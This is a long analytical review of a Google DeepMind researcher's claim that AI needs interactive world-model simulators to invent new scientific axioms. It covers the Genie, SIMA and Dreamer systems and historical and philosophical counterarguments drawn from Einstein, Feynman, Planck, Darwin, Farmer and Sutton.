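In December 2024 Google DeepMind moved to three-dimensional worlds with Genie 2, a model that a person or an AI agent controls with a keyboard and mouse (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024, *Genie 2*). An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, compresses the frames. A large transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the latest action. Genie 2 is a diffusion model, meaning it produces each frame by gradually removing noise. Its worlds lasted up to a minute, though most examples ran for ten to twenty seconds. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* gives the resolution as 360p (360 lines of picture).

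The announcement lists gravity among the things Genie 2 models. It also shows several videos that start from the same frame and diverge because the player acts differently, and calls these "counterfactual experiences". This is close to what Zahavy wants from a simulator. But in one of the announcement's outtakes, a ghost appears in a garden although the player has done nothing. An unprompted event like this would spoil the comparison in the elevator experiment.

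Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced the next version, Genie 3, in August 2025. It was the first version to respond in real time at full quality, at 24 frames per second and 720p, and its worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes. Its visual memory reached back about one minute, so a user could turn away from a building and find the same trees beside it on returning. This is hard to do frame by frame, because each frame builds on earlier ones and small errors accumulate. Genie 3 has no explicit three-dimensional map to correct them. Its developers describe the consistency as emergent, meaning that it arose from training without anyone designing it in.

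Genie 3 also introduced "promptable world events", typed instructions that change a running world, for example by altering the weather or adding a character. *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the abstract of a talk at the AI conference NeurIPS, presents these as a way to model counterfactuals. Cutting Zahavy's cable would probably have to be an event of this kind, since Parker-Holder and Fruchter concede that an agent can directly perform only a limited range of actions. The wording would then matter a great deal, because "the cable snaps" leaves the simulator to generate the consequences, while "the cabin falls and the ball floats" already includes them.

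On 29 January 2026, the day after Zahavy deposited his paper, Google opened Genie 3 to paying subscribers in the United States. In *Project Genie*, Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) describe the product as an experimental prototype that limits each world to 60 seconds. It did not yet include promptable events. They also warn that the worlds might not always adhere closely to "real-world physics", the most important limitation for Zahavy's purpose.

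A week later Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced that it had built its own world model on Genie 3 to test its driving software (Waymo, 2026). The model generates both camera images and images from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo says Genie 3 gained its knowledge of the world by training on a very large and varied set of videos. The company uses this knowledge to simulate scenes that cars almost never record, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) adds that Waymo expects the simulations to help it expand into more markets.

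Waymo's is the documented use closest to Zahavy's idea that simulation can stand in for missing observations. When it simulates an elephant on a road, however, both the elephant and the road are familiar, and only the combination is rare. The simulator can be useful if it combines them plausibly. Einstein's problem was different because he had to revise what everybody believed about one of the things he was combining.

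At Google's developer conference in May 2026, the team added real places from Street View, Google's collection of street-level photographs, as starting points, initially in the United States. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, the Genie researcher Jack Parker-Holder called Genie "more of a language model than a classic video model" because it generates one frame after another in response to what has happened so far. He also thought that world models were about where language models had been in 2021. Language models and Genie are more alike in training than Zahavy's contrast between them suggests. Both predict the next piece of a recording, and they differ mainly in what the recording contains and in Genie's dependence on actions.

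The newest version, Genie 4, dates from 27 October 2026. It became available to subscribers on 18 November, according to *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026). Users can now direct the camera, events and sound in ordinary language while the world is running. Hadsell and colleagues say Gemini Omni, a Google model that works with several media, anchors the simulation in real-world appearance and behavior, and other Gemini models help keep it coherent. Popular AI describes one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, as a guiding agent that watches the frames, plans the next steps and checks whether they have happened.

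This arrangement makes Genie 4 harder to use for Zahavy's purpose. If a Gemini model plans what happens after the cable breaks, part of the simulated outcome comes from a system trained on physics textbooks. The AI experimenting in the simulator might then get back what a language model could have given it directly.

| Version | Announced | How a user or agent acts | How long a world lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
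| Genie | February 2024 | Eight learned action codes | Memory of sixteen frames |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | Keyboard and mouse | Up to a minute |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | Navigation and typed events | A few minutes |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | Navigation and live instructions | Around a minute |

The last column does not show steady progress. Genie 4 supports shorter sessions than Google announced for Genie 3, and its developers still list interactions between several agents as an unsolved problem. Popular AI reports viewers' observations that a castle tower in one of the launch videos changes from square to round, and that a motorcyclist gains a helmet. It also notes that the launch included no reproducible test of the physics.

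### Agents that practise in simulation

Google DeepMind's main test subject for these worlds is SIMA, an AI agent that follows instructions in three-dimensional games. In Genie 2, the researchers had it open a red door or a blue one. In Genie 3, they gave it longer tasks, and the world model received only the agent's actions, not its goal, so it could not arrange the world to suit the task. The next version can also reason and hold a conversation. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), it carries out tasks in realistic Genie 3 worlds as well as in games, and improves by learning from experience it generates itself. *SIMA 2* lists robotics as a possible application and reports that the agent has a rather short memory of what it has done.

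SIMA 2 in Genie 3 is the closest example Google DeepMind has described of an AI working in Zahavy's synthetic laboratory. The agent intervenes, the world responds, and the agent gets better at reaching goals. It can learn to cross a room without stating the laws that govern how the room behaves, and its training doesn't require it to state them.

Dreamer 4, another Google DeepMind system, learns by practising entirely inside a world model. The researchers tested it on getting diamonds in Minecraft, a game of mining and building that generates a new world for every attempt. The task takes an experienced human about twenty minutes. An earlier Dreamer learned it by playing the game itself, without human examples. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent in its experiments found diamonds within 100 million steps.

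Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from recordings, without playing the game during training. It first learned to predict what happens after each action, then practised on those predictions. The agent chose an action, the world model generated the result, and training made the actions that led to success more likely. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds purely from recorded experience. It did much better than VPT, an earlier agent from OpenAI, while using a hundredth of the data. The system has two billion parameters, a fifth as many as the first Genie.

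The agent also performed better after practicing in the simulation than after only imitating the recorded players. The researchers then compared agents trained only by imitation, and those that started from the world model's internal representations did better than those that started from Gemma 3, one of Google's language models. This is some of the best experimental support for Zahavy's general outlook, since it indicates that learning to predict a world can teach a system things that a language model lacks.

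But Dreamer 4 does not support Zahavy's claim about axioms. The recordings it learned from already showed how Minecraft works, and finding a diamond was a clear measure of success. Einstein had neither a record of the physics he was looking for nor a comparably clear measure of success. Dreamer 4 learned to act well under rules that its world model had learned from the data, and its task did not require it to find a rule that the data did not contain.

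### What Google says the models are for

Genie's developers have described its purpose in much the same way since 2024. Bruce and colleagues hoped that it would supply the varied environments agents need for training, and Parker-Holder and colleagues said the same of Genie 2. The announcement of Genie 3 added education and testing agents for weaknesses. In Human Progress' *DeepMind thinks its new model presents a stepping stone toward AGI*, Shlomi Fruchter, who co-leads Genie's development with Parker-Holder, acknowledges the uses in education and games but says that the real value lies in training agents for general-purpose tasks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

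In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Parker-Holder says agents are trained in simulation because letting an untrained one loose in the real world would be dangerous and expensive. The interview mentions science as a school subject, with classes exploring the sea floor or walking around ancient Rome. The Genie 4 page lists uses in film, interactive learning, spatial design, play and agent training. It also describes early robotics work in which the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan and Genie 4 renders the steps. heise online reports that the team also has disaster simulation in mind.

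None of these papers, announcements and interviews lists inventing scientific theories as a purpose. Genie 4's demonstrations include a laboratory scene in which a robot arm dispenses liquid into a plate and sets off tiny electric sparks. The sparks appear because they were specified in the written prompt, and they don't show how the liquid would behave.

Google's world models could contribute indirectly to scientific revolutions. The company calls them a stepping stone to AGI, and an AI that could do most intellectual work might be expected to do theoretical physics too. But Google and Zahavy want to use the simulator differently. Google describes agents learning skills in it before they work in the real world, while Zahavy wants the AI to run experiments in it while thinking about a problem. A simulator used for training can get many details wrong and still be useful if the skills carry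 over, but one used for experiments will lead the AI to a false theory if it is wrong about the effect under study.

Google also intends its world models for filmmakers and game designers, who want worlds that break the rules. The prompts for Genie 4 include a landscape made entirely of stained glass, with a river of flowing glass, and a race between dragons. This versatility partly suits a theorist, who also has to imagine things that nobody has experienced. But a useful thought experiment changes one assumption and lets everything else follow from it, whereas a glass river can look right to a viewer without following from any assumption about glass. Fruchter says that the team mostly wants to simulate variants of the world we live in, which is somewhat closer to what Zahavy needs.

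He also says that "observation" in today's models means visual observation. In principle it could include smell or touch, and Zahavy's elevator would need touch.

### Hassabis on intuitive physics

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, considers world models essential for general AI and argues that they increasingly capture the underlying physical structure of the world. Zahavy cites a 2025 interview with Hassabis on "intuitive physics", the everyday sense of how things behave, such as a child's expectation that a dropped cup will fall.

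In its announcement of Genie 3, the company credits the video generators Veo 2 and Veo 3 with "a deep understanding of intuitive physics", but Zahavy attributes such models' apparent grasp of physics mostly to statistical correlation. If the company is right about Veo, a model can learn a good deal of physics from passive video, and it becomes less clear why Zahavy's laboratory has to be interactive. Both statements are somewhat imprecise, because a model could predict falling cups very well without representing gravity in a way that also applies to planets. Only tests of physical accuracy can show how far a given model's knowledge goes.

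Hassabis, the company's leader, also influenced the paper more directly. In an author's note, Zahavy recalls an interview in which Hassabis ranked scientific invention as the highest form of creativity, and says this prompted him to ask how AI might achieve it. Hassabis regards world models as essential to general AI, but that does not mean he accepts Zahavy's answer, in particular the claim that language models are structurally incapable of inventing axioms.

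### Zahavy and the Genie team

Zahavy's documented connections to Genie are loose. His paper lists Google DeepMind as his affiliation and carries the company's copyright line. Satinder Singh and Matthew Lai, who co-wrote the first Genie paper, had also written with him the paper on creative chess behind his Penrose example. Hassabis co-wrote the chess paper too, and is credited as an author on the Genie 2 announcement.

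Zahavy is not credited on the first three versions of Genie. His background is in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward, and he says the ideas in the paper took shape in 2024 while he was working on AlphaProof, where he kept a running document on computational creativity. He thanks the company's Discovery team and three people by name, and none of those three is in the Genie credits either.

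His references also suggest that he was writing as an interested outsider to the Genie project. By January 2026, Genie 3 had been public for more than five months and had features that would have helped his case, such as events that users trigger by typing, yet he cites only the 2024 platform-game model. For the general criticism that current AI lacks an internal model of the world, he cites Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, prominent researchers outside the company. The references don't settle the question, since he may well have talked to the team without saying so.

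The paper fits a broader line of thinking at Google DeepMind. The Decoder connects Genie 3 with an essay by the reinforcement learning researchers Richard Sutton and David Silver, who want AI to rely less on human data and more on its own experience. Silver was also one of Zahavy's co-authors on AlphaProof. Zahavy similarly emphasizes experience in explaining where theories come from. But he criticizes the company's discovery system AlphaEvolve for lacking the jump, and he thinks less of Veo's grasp of physics than the Genie team does.

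There is no sign that the Genie team has taken up Zahavy's proposal. Three months after he presented the paper at ICML, Google DeepMind launched Genie 4 for films, games, learning, robots and training agents. Genie, the simulator in his argument, is a company project with other aims, and on the published evidence the plan to use its successors to invent theories is his own.

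## The view that discovery does not need simulated experience

Zahavy bases his case for simulators on a single example, Einstein's discovery of the equivalence principle, which he says came from simulating the experience of falling. His critics reply that scientists have reached new axioms in other ways, and that a machine might too. The historical record also gives some reason to doubt that Einstein made the discovery this way.

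### What led Einstein to general relativity

Around 1920, Einstein wrote about his "happiest thought", the observer falling from a roof, more than twelve years after he had it. The passage Zahavy quotes does not mention what falling feels like. But in a lecture in Kyoto in 1922, also long after the event, Einstein recalled realizing that a person in free fall would not feel his own weight.

Einstein's 1907 review article is closer to the event. In it he compares two reference systems, one accelerating uniformly and one at rest in a uniform gravitational field, and assumes that the same physical laws hold in both because all bodies accelerate equally in a gravitational field. He mentions no observer or sensation, but the article shows how he justified the idea, which may not be how he came to it.

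Einstein gave a third account in a lecture in Glasgow in 1933. He had first tried to fit gravity into special relativity, but found that a body's rate of fall would then depend on its horizontal speed or internal energy, which contradicted the law that all bodies fall at the same rate. He recalled being astonished by that law and guessing that it held the key to a deeper understanding of inertia and gravity. If he remembered correctly, his surprise came from a conflict between a theoretical requirement and a known fact, and a system that only reads physics could in principle find the same conflict.

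John Norton, Zahavy's main source for the history, has studied this failed attempt in detail. His view of thought experiments does not support Zahavy's case. Norton holds that a thought experiment is an argument with picturesque details, and that its conclusion follows from its premises just as well without those details. Other philosophers disagree. Even if Norton is right, the details may still have helped Einstein find the argument.

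Imagined falling accounts for only a small part of the theory in any case. Zahavy's account suggests a source for each of the seven assumptions on his list:

| Requirement | Source |
|---|---|
| The laws of physics hold in every frame of reference | Ernst Mach's criticism of the special status of unaccelerated frames |
| Equivalence principle | The equal fall of all bodies, and the imagined free fall |
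| Falling bodies follow the straightest paths in spacetime | The geometry of curved surfaces |
| The energy of gravity itself produces gravity | Deduction from *E* = *mc*² and the equality of the two masses |
| The stress-energy tensor is the source of gravity | Max von Laue's work |
| The field equation resembles Newtonian gravity's | Newtonian theory |
| The theory agrees with Newton's where gravity is weak | Newtonian theory |

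Einstein's move to curved geometry involved another thought experiment, about a rotating disk. According to special relativity, a measuring rod laid along the rim contracts because it moves lengthwise, while a rod laid along a radius does not. More rods therefore fit around the rim, so the measured circumference is more than π times the diameter, which contradicts Euclid's geometry. The historian John Stachel called this the "missing link" between the equivalence principle and curved spacetime. The argument depends on the contraction, which nobody has ever felt, so Einstein must have got it from a theory.

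Formal requirements also mattered at the end of Einstein's search. By Zahavy's account, he discovered in 1915 that his draft theory could not handle rotation and that his proof of its uniqueness was flawed, and he went back to requiring equations that work in all coordinate systems. Historians still disagree about what guided him in those last months. Norton emphasizes mathematics, while Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn emphasize physical considerations such as the conservation of energy. Neither explanation involves imagined sensation. Zahavy can still reply that the whole search started from a fall Einstein imagined in 1907.

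### Feynman's route to the same equations

In an August 2026 blog post, *Hot take: LLM can "jump"*, Yong Zheng-Xin argued that Einstein's route to general relativity was not the only one. As Balani and Panda summarize the objection, Richard Feynman later reached the same field equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory.

Quantum field theory describes a force as an exchange of particles. Gravity acts over enormous distances, so its particle, the graviton, should have no mass. The particle's spin determines what kind of force it carries. A particle of spin 1, like the photon, makes like charges repel, but gravity pulls all matter together. A massless particle of spin 0 would not affect light, but astronomers have seen gravity bend it. The simplest remaining choice is spin 2.

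For a weak gravitational field *h*, written in a convenient form, this leads to

□*h*ᵢₖ = −(16π*G*/*c*⁴) *T*ᵢₖ

where □ describes how waves spread, *G* is Newton's constant and *T*ᵢₖ is the energy and momentum of matter. The equation is consistent only if matter conserves its energy and momentum. But matter under the influence of gravity exchanges energy with the gravitational field, so its own energy changes. Physicists can repair this by adding the field's energy to the right-hand side. The repair alters the field, which calls for a further correction, and so on without end. The whole series of corrections adds up to Einstein's equations.

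The equivalence principle can be derived without Einstein's elevator thought experiment. Steven Weinberg showed in 1964 that a massless spin-2 particle has to interact equally strongly with every form of energy, which makes inertial and gravitational mass equal. A principle assumed as an axiom in one theory can thus be derived as a theorem in another, so Zahavy's claim that deduction could not have produced the equivalence principle is true only relative to the premises Einstein had.

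But Zahavy is asking about those premises, so the objection does not answer his question. In 1907 nobody had heard of a particle's spin. Quantum mechanics was almost two decades away, and Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli published the equations for a spin-2 field only in 1939. The argument against spin 0 uses the bending of starlight, which astronomers first measured in 1919 to test Einstein's theory. Feynman also knew which theory he wanted to reach, and the physicist Thanu Padmanabhan has argued that derivations of this kind rely on extra assumptions borrowed from general relativity. Yong Zheng-Xin's argument still requires a jump, because someone had to invent quantum theory before Feynman could start from it.

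A better example for his purpose comes from Einstein's own time. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström built a field theory of gravity within special relativity. After criticism from Einstein, he revised it to respect the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. Einstein and Adriaan Fokker then showed in 1914 that the revised theory could be rewritten as a theory of curved spacetime. The theory was wrong, since it predicted that gravity does not bend light. But the episode shows that physicists of the period could reach curved spacetime by repairing a field theory until it fitted a known fact, although by then they also had Einstein's ideas to draw on.

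### Planck and the quantum

Balani and Panda look for a jump without simulation in a different discovery. In 1900 Max Planck introduced the assumption that matter exchanges energy with radiation in separate amounts, *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* a new constant. Balani and Panda say that an absurd prediction forced him to it. Classical physics gives every mode of vibration of the radiation in a hot oven the same average energy, *kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Because the number of modes grows with the square of the frequency, the energy per unit of volume and frequency is

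(8π*ν*²/*c*³) × *kT*

and the total over all frequencies is infinite. Physicists call this the ultraviolet catastrophe. On this account Planck found the contradiction in the mathematics and resolved it there, without imagining any bodily experience.

Historians of physics such as Martin Klein and Helge Kragh reject this story. Planck did not regard the equal sharing of energy among the modes as a law he had to obey, and Paul Ehrenfest did not name the catastrophe until 1911. Planck had been defending Wien's law, which does not predict infinite energy. In the autumn of 1900, Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum measured infrared radiation and found that Wien's law failed at long wavelengths, the opposite end of the spectrum from the supposed catastrophe. Rubens told Planck about the results on 7 October, and Planck presented a new formula on the 19th.

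He found it by combining two expressions for how the entropy *S* of a vibrating charge depends on its energy *U*. Wien's law corresponds to the first of these, and the new infrared measurements to the second:

d²*S*/d*U*² = −*a*/*U*

d²*S*/d*U*² = −*b*/*U*²

Planck wrote down a simple expression that behaves like the first when *U* is small and like the second when *U* is large:

d²*S*/d*U*² = −*b* / [*U*(*U* + *b*/*a*)]

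From this he obtained

*U* = *hν* / (e^(*hν*/*kT*) − 1)

which fitted the measurements. Only then did he look for a reason why it should be true. By December he had found that he could derive it with Ludwig Boltzmann's method of counting arrangements, provided that he divided the energy into portions of size *hν*.

Balani and Panda quote Planck's remark that "a theoretical interpretation had to be found at any cost". He wrote this in a 1931 letter, about a formula he already had. In the same letter he recalled that classical physics would have let all energy drain from matter into radiation, so the catastrophe does appear in his recollections, though thirty years later. Balani and Panda say they are not offering a new historical account. They also acknowledge that Planck's formula already fitted the data without quantization, which is hard to reconcile with their picture of a theory in collapse.

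Planck had what Zahavy says Einstein lacked, a clear gap between prediction and measurement, and he closed it partly by fitting a curve. But the idea of dividing energy into portions came from neither the curve nor classical theory, and there is no sign that he got it from an imagined sensation. He is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that every jump needs simulated experience, but a poor one to the claim that a jump needs it when data are scarce, because he had measurements to work from.

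### Whether errors must cost energy

Balani and Panda go on to propose a different missing ingredient. They think a system will abandon a rule only if holding on to it becomes physically expensive. They call a system thermodynamically coupled if

∂*E*_cost/∂*ε* > 0, with *ε* = |*ŷ* − *y*\*|

Here *E*_cost is the physical cost of an operation, *ŷ* is the system's answer and *y*\* is the correct one. The physical cost increases with the size of the error. They argue that a system can produce a genuinely new axiom only if it has this property, and that language models lack it because a wrong answer uses no more electricity than a right one.

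The word "cost" has several meanings in this argument. In the definition it means energy used for computing. In Planck's case it means the absurdity of an infinite prediction, and in Boltzmann's it means the hostility he met for defending atoms. An infinite quantity in an equation did not make Planck's brain use more energy. His brain could respond only to a discrepancy he had noticed, not to the distance between his theory and the truth, which he did not know. A language model can also find a discrepancy and use more computation to work on it.

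The criterion also rules out Einstein. If Newton's theory had almost no error to correct in 1907, as Zahavy says, Einstein had almost nothing to escape, yet he produced a new axiom. Balani and Panda could count the conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity as an error, but a language model can find that kind of error in text.

Their theorem concerns another quantity, the entropy of a model's next word:

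*H* = −Σ *P*ᵢ log *P*ᵢ

where *P*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to each possible word. *H* is low when the model strongly favors one word and high when it spreads its bets. The theorem states that, for a model with fixed weights and a fixed sampling temperature (a setting that controls randomness), the preceding text alone determines *H*. This is true and fairly obvious. Balani and Panda then infer that *H* is independent of whether the text describes a familiar problem or one that goes beyond the training data, which does not follow. The unfamiliarity of a problem is itself a property of the text, so *H* could track it perfectly. In the same way, the surrounding air determines a thermometer's reading, and for that reason the reading tells us something about the air.

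Whether entropy rises on harder problems therefore has to be tested, and Balani and Panda cite 2026 measurements by Ahmed Gamal Eldin. He tested three Llama models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on tasks ranging from recalling established results to reasoning about unfamiliar physical situations. The largest model answered all the recall tasks correctly but only 17% of the most unfamiliar ones, while its entropy differed by just 0.011 nats. (A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats.) Each model's entropy varied by between 0.011 and 0.028 nats. In a test of GPT-4o-mini with 1,000 examples, accuracy varied by 33.2 percentage points and entropy by 0.019 nats.

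These figures suggest that the models were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. That is a real weakness in how the models judge their answers, but people have also proposed new theories with misplaced confidence. The figures also don't measure energy, and all the models are old by the standards of 2026. Balani and Panda acknowledge that their criterion would be in doubt if a coupled system, which they have not built, became better at judging its errors without producing better hypotheses.

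### Discovery by analogy and from human practice

Charles Darwin is another example besides Planck. The blog post *Do It Like Darwin* argues that he could have found natural selection by connecting two pieces of existing knowledge. Charles Lyell's geology showed how small changes add up over immense periods, and breeders had long produced new varieties of dogs and pigeons by choosing which animals reproduced. Darwin's step was to see that the environment could also determine which animals reproduce. In the comments, a reader objected that Darwin had gathered a great deal of evidence on the *Beagle*, and the author withdrew a remark that Darwin had collected no geological data. The post shows at most that Darwin could have made the discovery without this fieldwork, which is easy to say in hindsight. But nobody in the exchange attributes the discovery to an imagined sensation.

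In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Silvère Gangloff gives examples from mathematics. Alan Turing invented his abstract computing machine by describing mathematically how a human clerk follows a rulebook. Anyone can watch such a clerk, so Turing did not need to know how the work feels. Évariste Galois studied the ways of rearranging an equation's solutions to explain why some fifth-degree equations can be solved in terms of roots and others cannot, and this work helped found group theory. But Gangloff thinks language models lack a way to pick out a practice like the clerk's as worth formalizing, and that a world model might help with one kind of invention, importing ideas from physics into mathematics.

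### Farmer's identity abduction

In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) describes one way a machine without a body or a simulator might make such connections. He calls it identity abduction, which means proposing that two separately developed structures are really the same and stating which parts correspond. For example, the same equation describes the oscillations of a weight on a spring and of an electric circuit with a coil and a capacitor, with charge corresponding to the weight's displacement and the coil's inductance to its mass. A single mismatch refutes a proposed identity, whereas a loose analogy can remain suggestive despite mismatches.

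Farmer sets four conditions: nobody may have supplied the correspondence in the prompt or its context, the proposal must map named objects onto each other, it must have a consequence that others can check, and the check must come after the proposal. He uses these to attack the thesis that scientific abduction requires a reasoner to interact continuously with the physical world. He accepts that bodies are one route to new hypotheses and that people with bodies created the diagrams and notation a machine would use. He denies only that a reasoner needs a body during every act of abduction.

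His alternative to bodily experience is a change of representation. Redrawing a series of measurements as a graph of position against velocity adds no data, but it can reveal a cycle. Farmer also thinks that different disciplines tend to draw the same mathematics in the same way. For example, physicists often draw a certain kind of field as short lines without arrowheads, because the field looks the same after half a turn. Researchers in two disciplines with different vocabularies might then recognize from their diagrams that they use the same mathematics.

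He turns this into a procedure that he calls the Abduction Loop:

1. The system draws a theory in several standard ways, such as maps and networks, because each brings out different features.
2. It breaks the drawings into recurring elements and records their structure, including symmetry, hierarchy and direction of flow.
3. It searches the figures of other fields for elements that seem to encode the same mathematics, and filters out those that only look similar.
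4. It traces each match to its source and writes out the proposed correspondence.
5. It tries to refute the correspondence by comparing properties it can calculate, and someone or something other than the model that made the proposal must be able to reproduce the check. If no proposal survives, the system reports that it found nothing.

Confirmed matches join the stock of known equivalences, and the next round can draw on them.

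The procedure grew out of a session on 10 July 2026. Farmer showed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a figure about gravitational-wave memory, the lasting distortion that a passing gravitational wave leaves behind. He asked it to search the web for similar-looking images and to examine their sources for ideas that might improve the model in the figure. Claude noticed a resemblance to the maps that cosmologists use to infer the distribution of matter from slight distortions in the shapes of galaxies. It proposed that the two calculations have the same mathematical core. In both, the strength of the response to a pattern on the sphere depends on

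(*ℓ* − 1)*ℓ*(*ℓ* + 1)(*ℓ* + 2)

where *ℓ* is larger for finer patterns. The product is zero for *ℓ* = 0 and *ℓ* = 1, so both calculations are blind to the same two kinds of broad pattern. In a numerical test, the cosmologists' method recovered an artificial memory signal almost exactly for all finer patterns.

Farmer acknowledges weaknesses in this episode. He supplied the search strategy, and the figure contained labels and equations, so the resemblance between the drawings may not have been what mattered. He cannot rule out that information leaked in from earlier sessions. The checks were part of the same workflow as the proposal, and nobody has replicated them independently. He has designed a benchmark of thirty cases but has not yet run it. He also does not claim that the correspondence is new. Cosmologists took the relevant mathematics from Ezra Newman and Roger Penrose's 1966 work on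 gravitational radiation, so the two fields are less separate than they look.

The thesis Farmer attacks is also stronger than Zahavy's, which requires a simulator but not continuous contact with the physical world. But Claude had no simulator in this session either, so if the episode counts as a jump, it is evidence against Zahavy's thesis too.

It is less clear whether this is the same kind of jump as Einstein's. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may be an identity abduction, and it seems to meet Farmer's four conditions. But the Abduction Loop would probably have rejected it at the fifth step, because according to the physics of 1907, light behaves differently in the accelerating cabin than in the one on the Earth. Farmer's procedure is suited to finding connections within accepted theories, and he does not expect it to propose the causes or mechanisms behind phenomena.

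### One route among several

Zahavy's best reply is that simulation may be one sufficient route to new axioms, even if it is not a necessary one. He could then accept that Planck, Darwin and Turing took other routes. This reading fits parts of his January text, where he writes that world models offer "a pathway" and limits the proposal to the physical sciences. But he also makes the stronger claim there that the creative leap "demands" physically consistent world models, and in the conference abstract of *Position* they still offer "the necessary sensory grounding".

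The softer claim, that simulation is sufficient for discovery but not necessary, is easier to defend, but it does not support the paper's title. If there are other routes, a language model without a simulator might take one of them, and Zahavy would have to show that it can't. Even "sufficient" is too strong. Einstein's imagined fall led to general relativity only in combination with special relativity, the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, and eight years of further work, so it would be safer to say that simulation can help.

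Zahavy could answer Farmer with a distinction that The Decoder reports, between choosing among known explanations and inventing one that has no words yet. He could say that Claude invented nothing because it connected two pieces of existing mathematics. But the equivalence principle, his main example of a jump, needed no new words either, so ruling out connections between known things would rule it out too.

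He has a better answer to the historical cases, which is that Planck, Darwin, Turing and Galois all had bodies and a lifetime of experience. Their discoveries therefore cannot show that a system without either could have made them. Farmer replies, much as Floridi and his co-authors do about meaning, that language models inherit the benefits of that experience through training. That holds for whatever people wrote down, but it would not hold for a physicist's unwritten sense of which coincidences are worth pursuing, if that sense depends on having lived in a physical world.

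## The view that a simulation cannot replace real experiments

Other critics agree with Zahavy that text alone will not lead a machine to new theories, but they doubt that a simulator supplies what is missing. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks an AI has to try things out and keep what works. He and David Silver have argued that it should do this in the real world. The sociologist Harry Collins thinks an AI would have to belong to a community of scientists.

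### Sutton's missing step

In his June 2026 talk *AI Creativity and Discovery*, Sutton applies an old joke about a referee's report to all generative AI that learns only by supervised learning, which means imitating examples. The referee calls a work both novel and good, but adds that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. Sutton argues that when such a system stays close to its examples, the quality comes from the people who made them, and that any departures are random. He includes "even new methods for learning world models", so on his view Zahavy gains little by replacing one system that learns by imitation with another.

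Sutton says discovery takes three steps, which are variation, evaluation and selective retention. The chess program AlphaZero tries many moves, learns from the results which ones win, and becomes more likely to play those. Evolution and the scientific method work the same way. A generative model produces variation because it makes each choice partly at random. But it has learned only to imitate and cannot judge what it produces, so a new idea "flickers into existence" and is lost.

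A simple calculation shows how much evaluation matters. Suppose that one in a thousand of a model's ideas is both new and good, and that the model produces *n* ideas independently. The chance that at least one of them is good is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which for *n* = 5,000 is more than 99%. A system that can recognize a good idea will almost certainly end up with one. A system that has to pick blindly still has a chance of one in a thousand.

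The calculation also shows that Sutton overstates his case when he says that generative output is never both novel and good. If that were true, evaluation would not help, because none of the new ideas would be worth keeping. He is more careful later in the talk, where he describes useful variation as partly informed and partly blind. He can defend the weaker claim that a system that only imitates has no way to identify which of its new ideas are good.

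None of this requires contact with the real world. Sutton's examples of systems capable of discovery include AlphaGo and GT Sophy, which races simulated cars. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* lists a high reward in a simulated environment as one kind of evaluation that would count. Sutton could therefore accept Zahavy's simulator as a place for an AI to try things out, but he would ask what goal it was pursuing there.

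This objection is hard to answer in the case of Einstein's elevator thought experiment. Sutton says that some theories explain the data better than others, which gives a system a way to choose between them. But in 1907 Newton's theory and the equivalence principle would have explained the data equally well, so the missing error signal is a problem for Sutton too.

### Language models that check their work

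The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) agrees that discovery needs evaluation, but argues that Sutton's own counterexamples contradict his verdict on language models. One is Claude Code, a language model that writes programs, runs them and checks whether they work. If Claude Code can discover things, being a language model does not prevent discovery.

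Sutton partly anticipates this objection. He says that developers have extended some language models beyond supervised learning, and that his criticism applies to a model only to the extent that it still depends on supervised learning. This qualification saves his argument but makes it much less important, since developers now routinely train their models by trial and error and connect them to tools that check the results. The objection succeeds against anyone who cites Sutton to show that language models as a class cannot make discoveries.

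It is less clear what happens where no automatic check exists. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that most recent discoveries made with AI have come in areas where verification is relatively fast, such as mathematics. Elsewhere, a language model could judge its own ideas, but some evidence suggests that it would do so poorly. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports a study in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from their own papers. Automated judges, including leading language models, agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. A smaller model did up to 27% better after the researchers trained it on these ratings. However, the scientists are an imperfect standard for revolutionary ideas, because they preferred ideas that resembled their own.

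### Silver and Sutton on experience

An earlier essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), makes a stronger case for contact with reality. It defines experience as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. Silver and Sutton want agents that keep learning over months or years, act through instruments as well as conversation, and receive what they call grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. Many language models instead learn from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, and who therefore cannot reward a strategy whose value they fail to see.

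Silver and Sutton base their argument about science on history. An AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. They say that people got beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles, and that an agent without this contact with the real world would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

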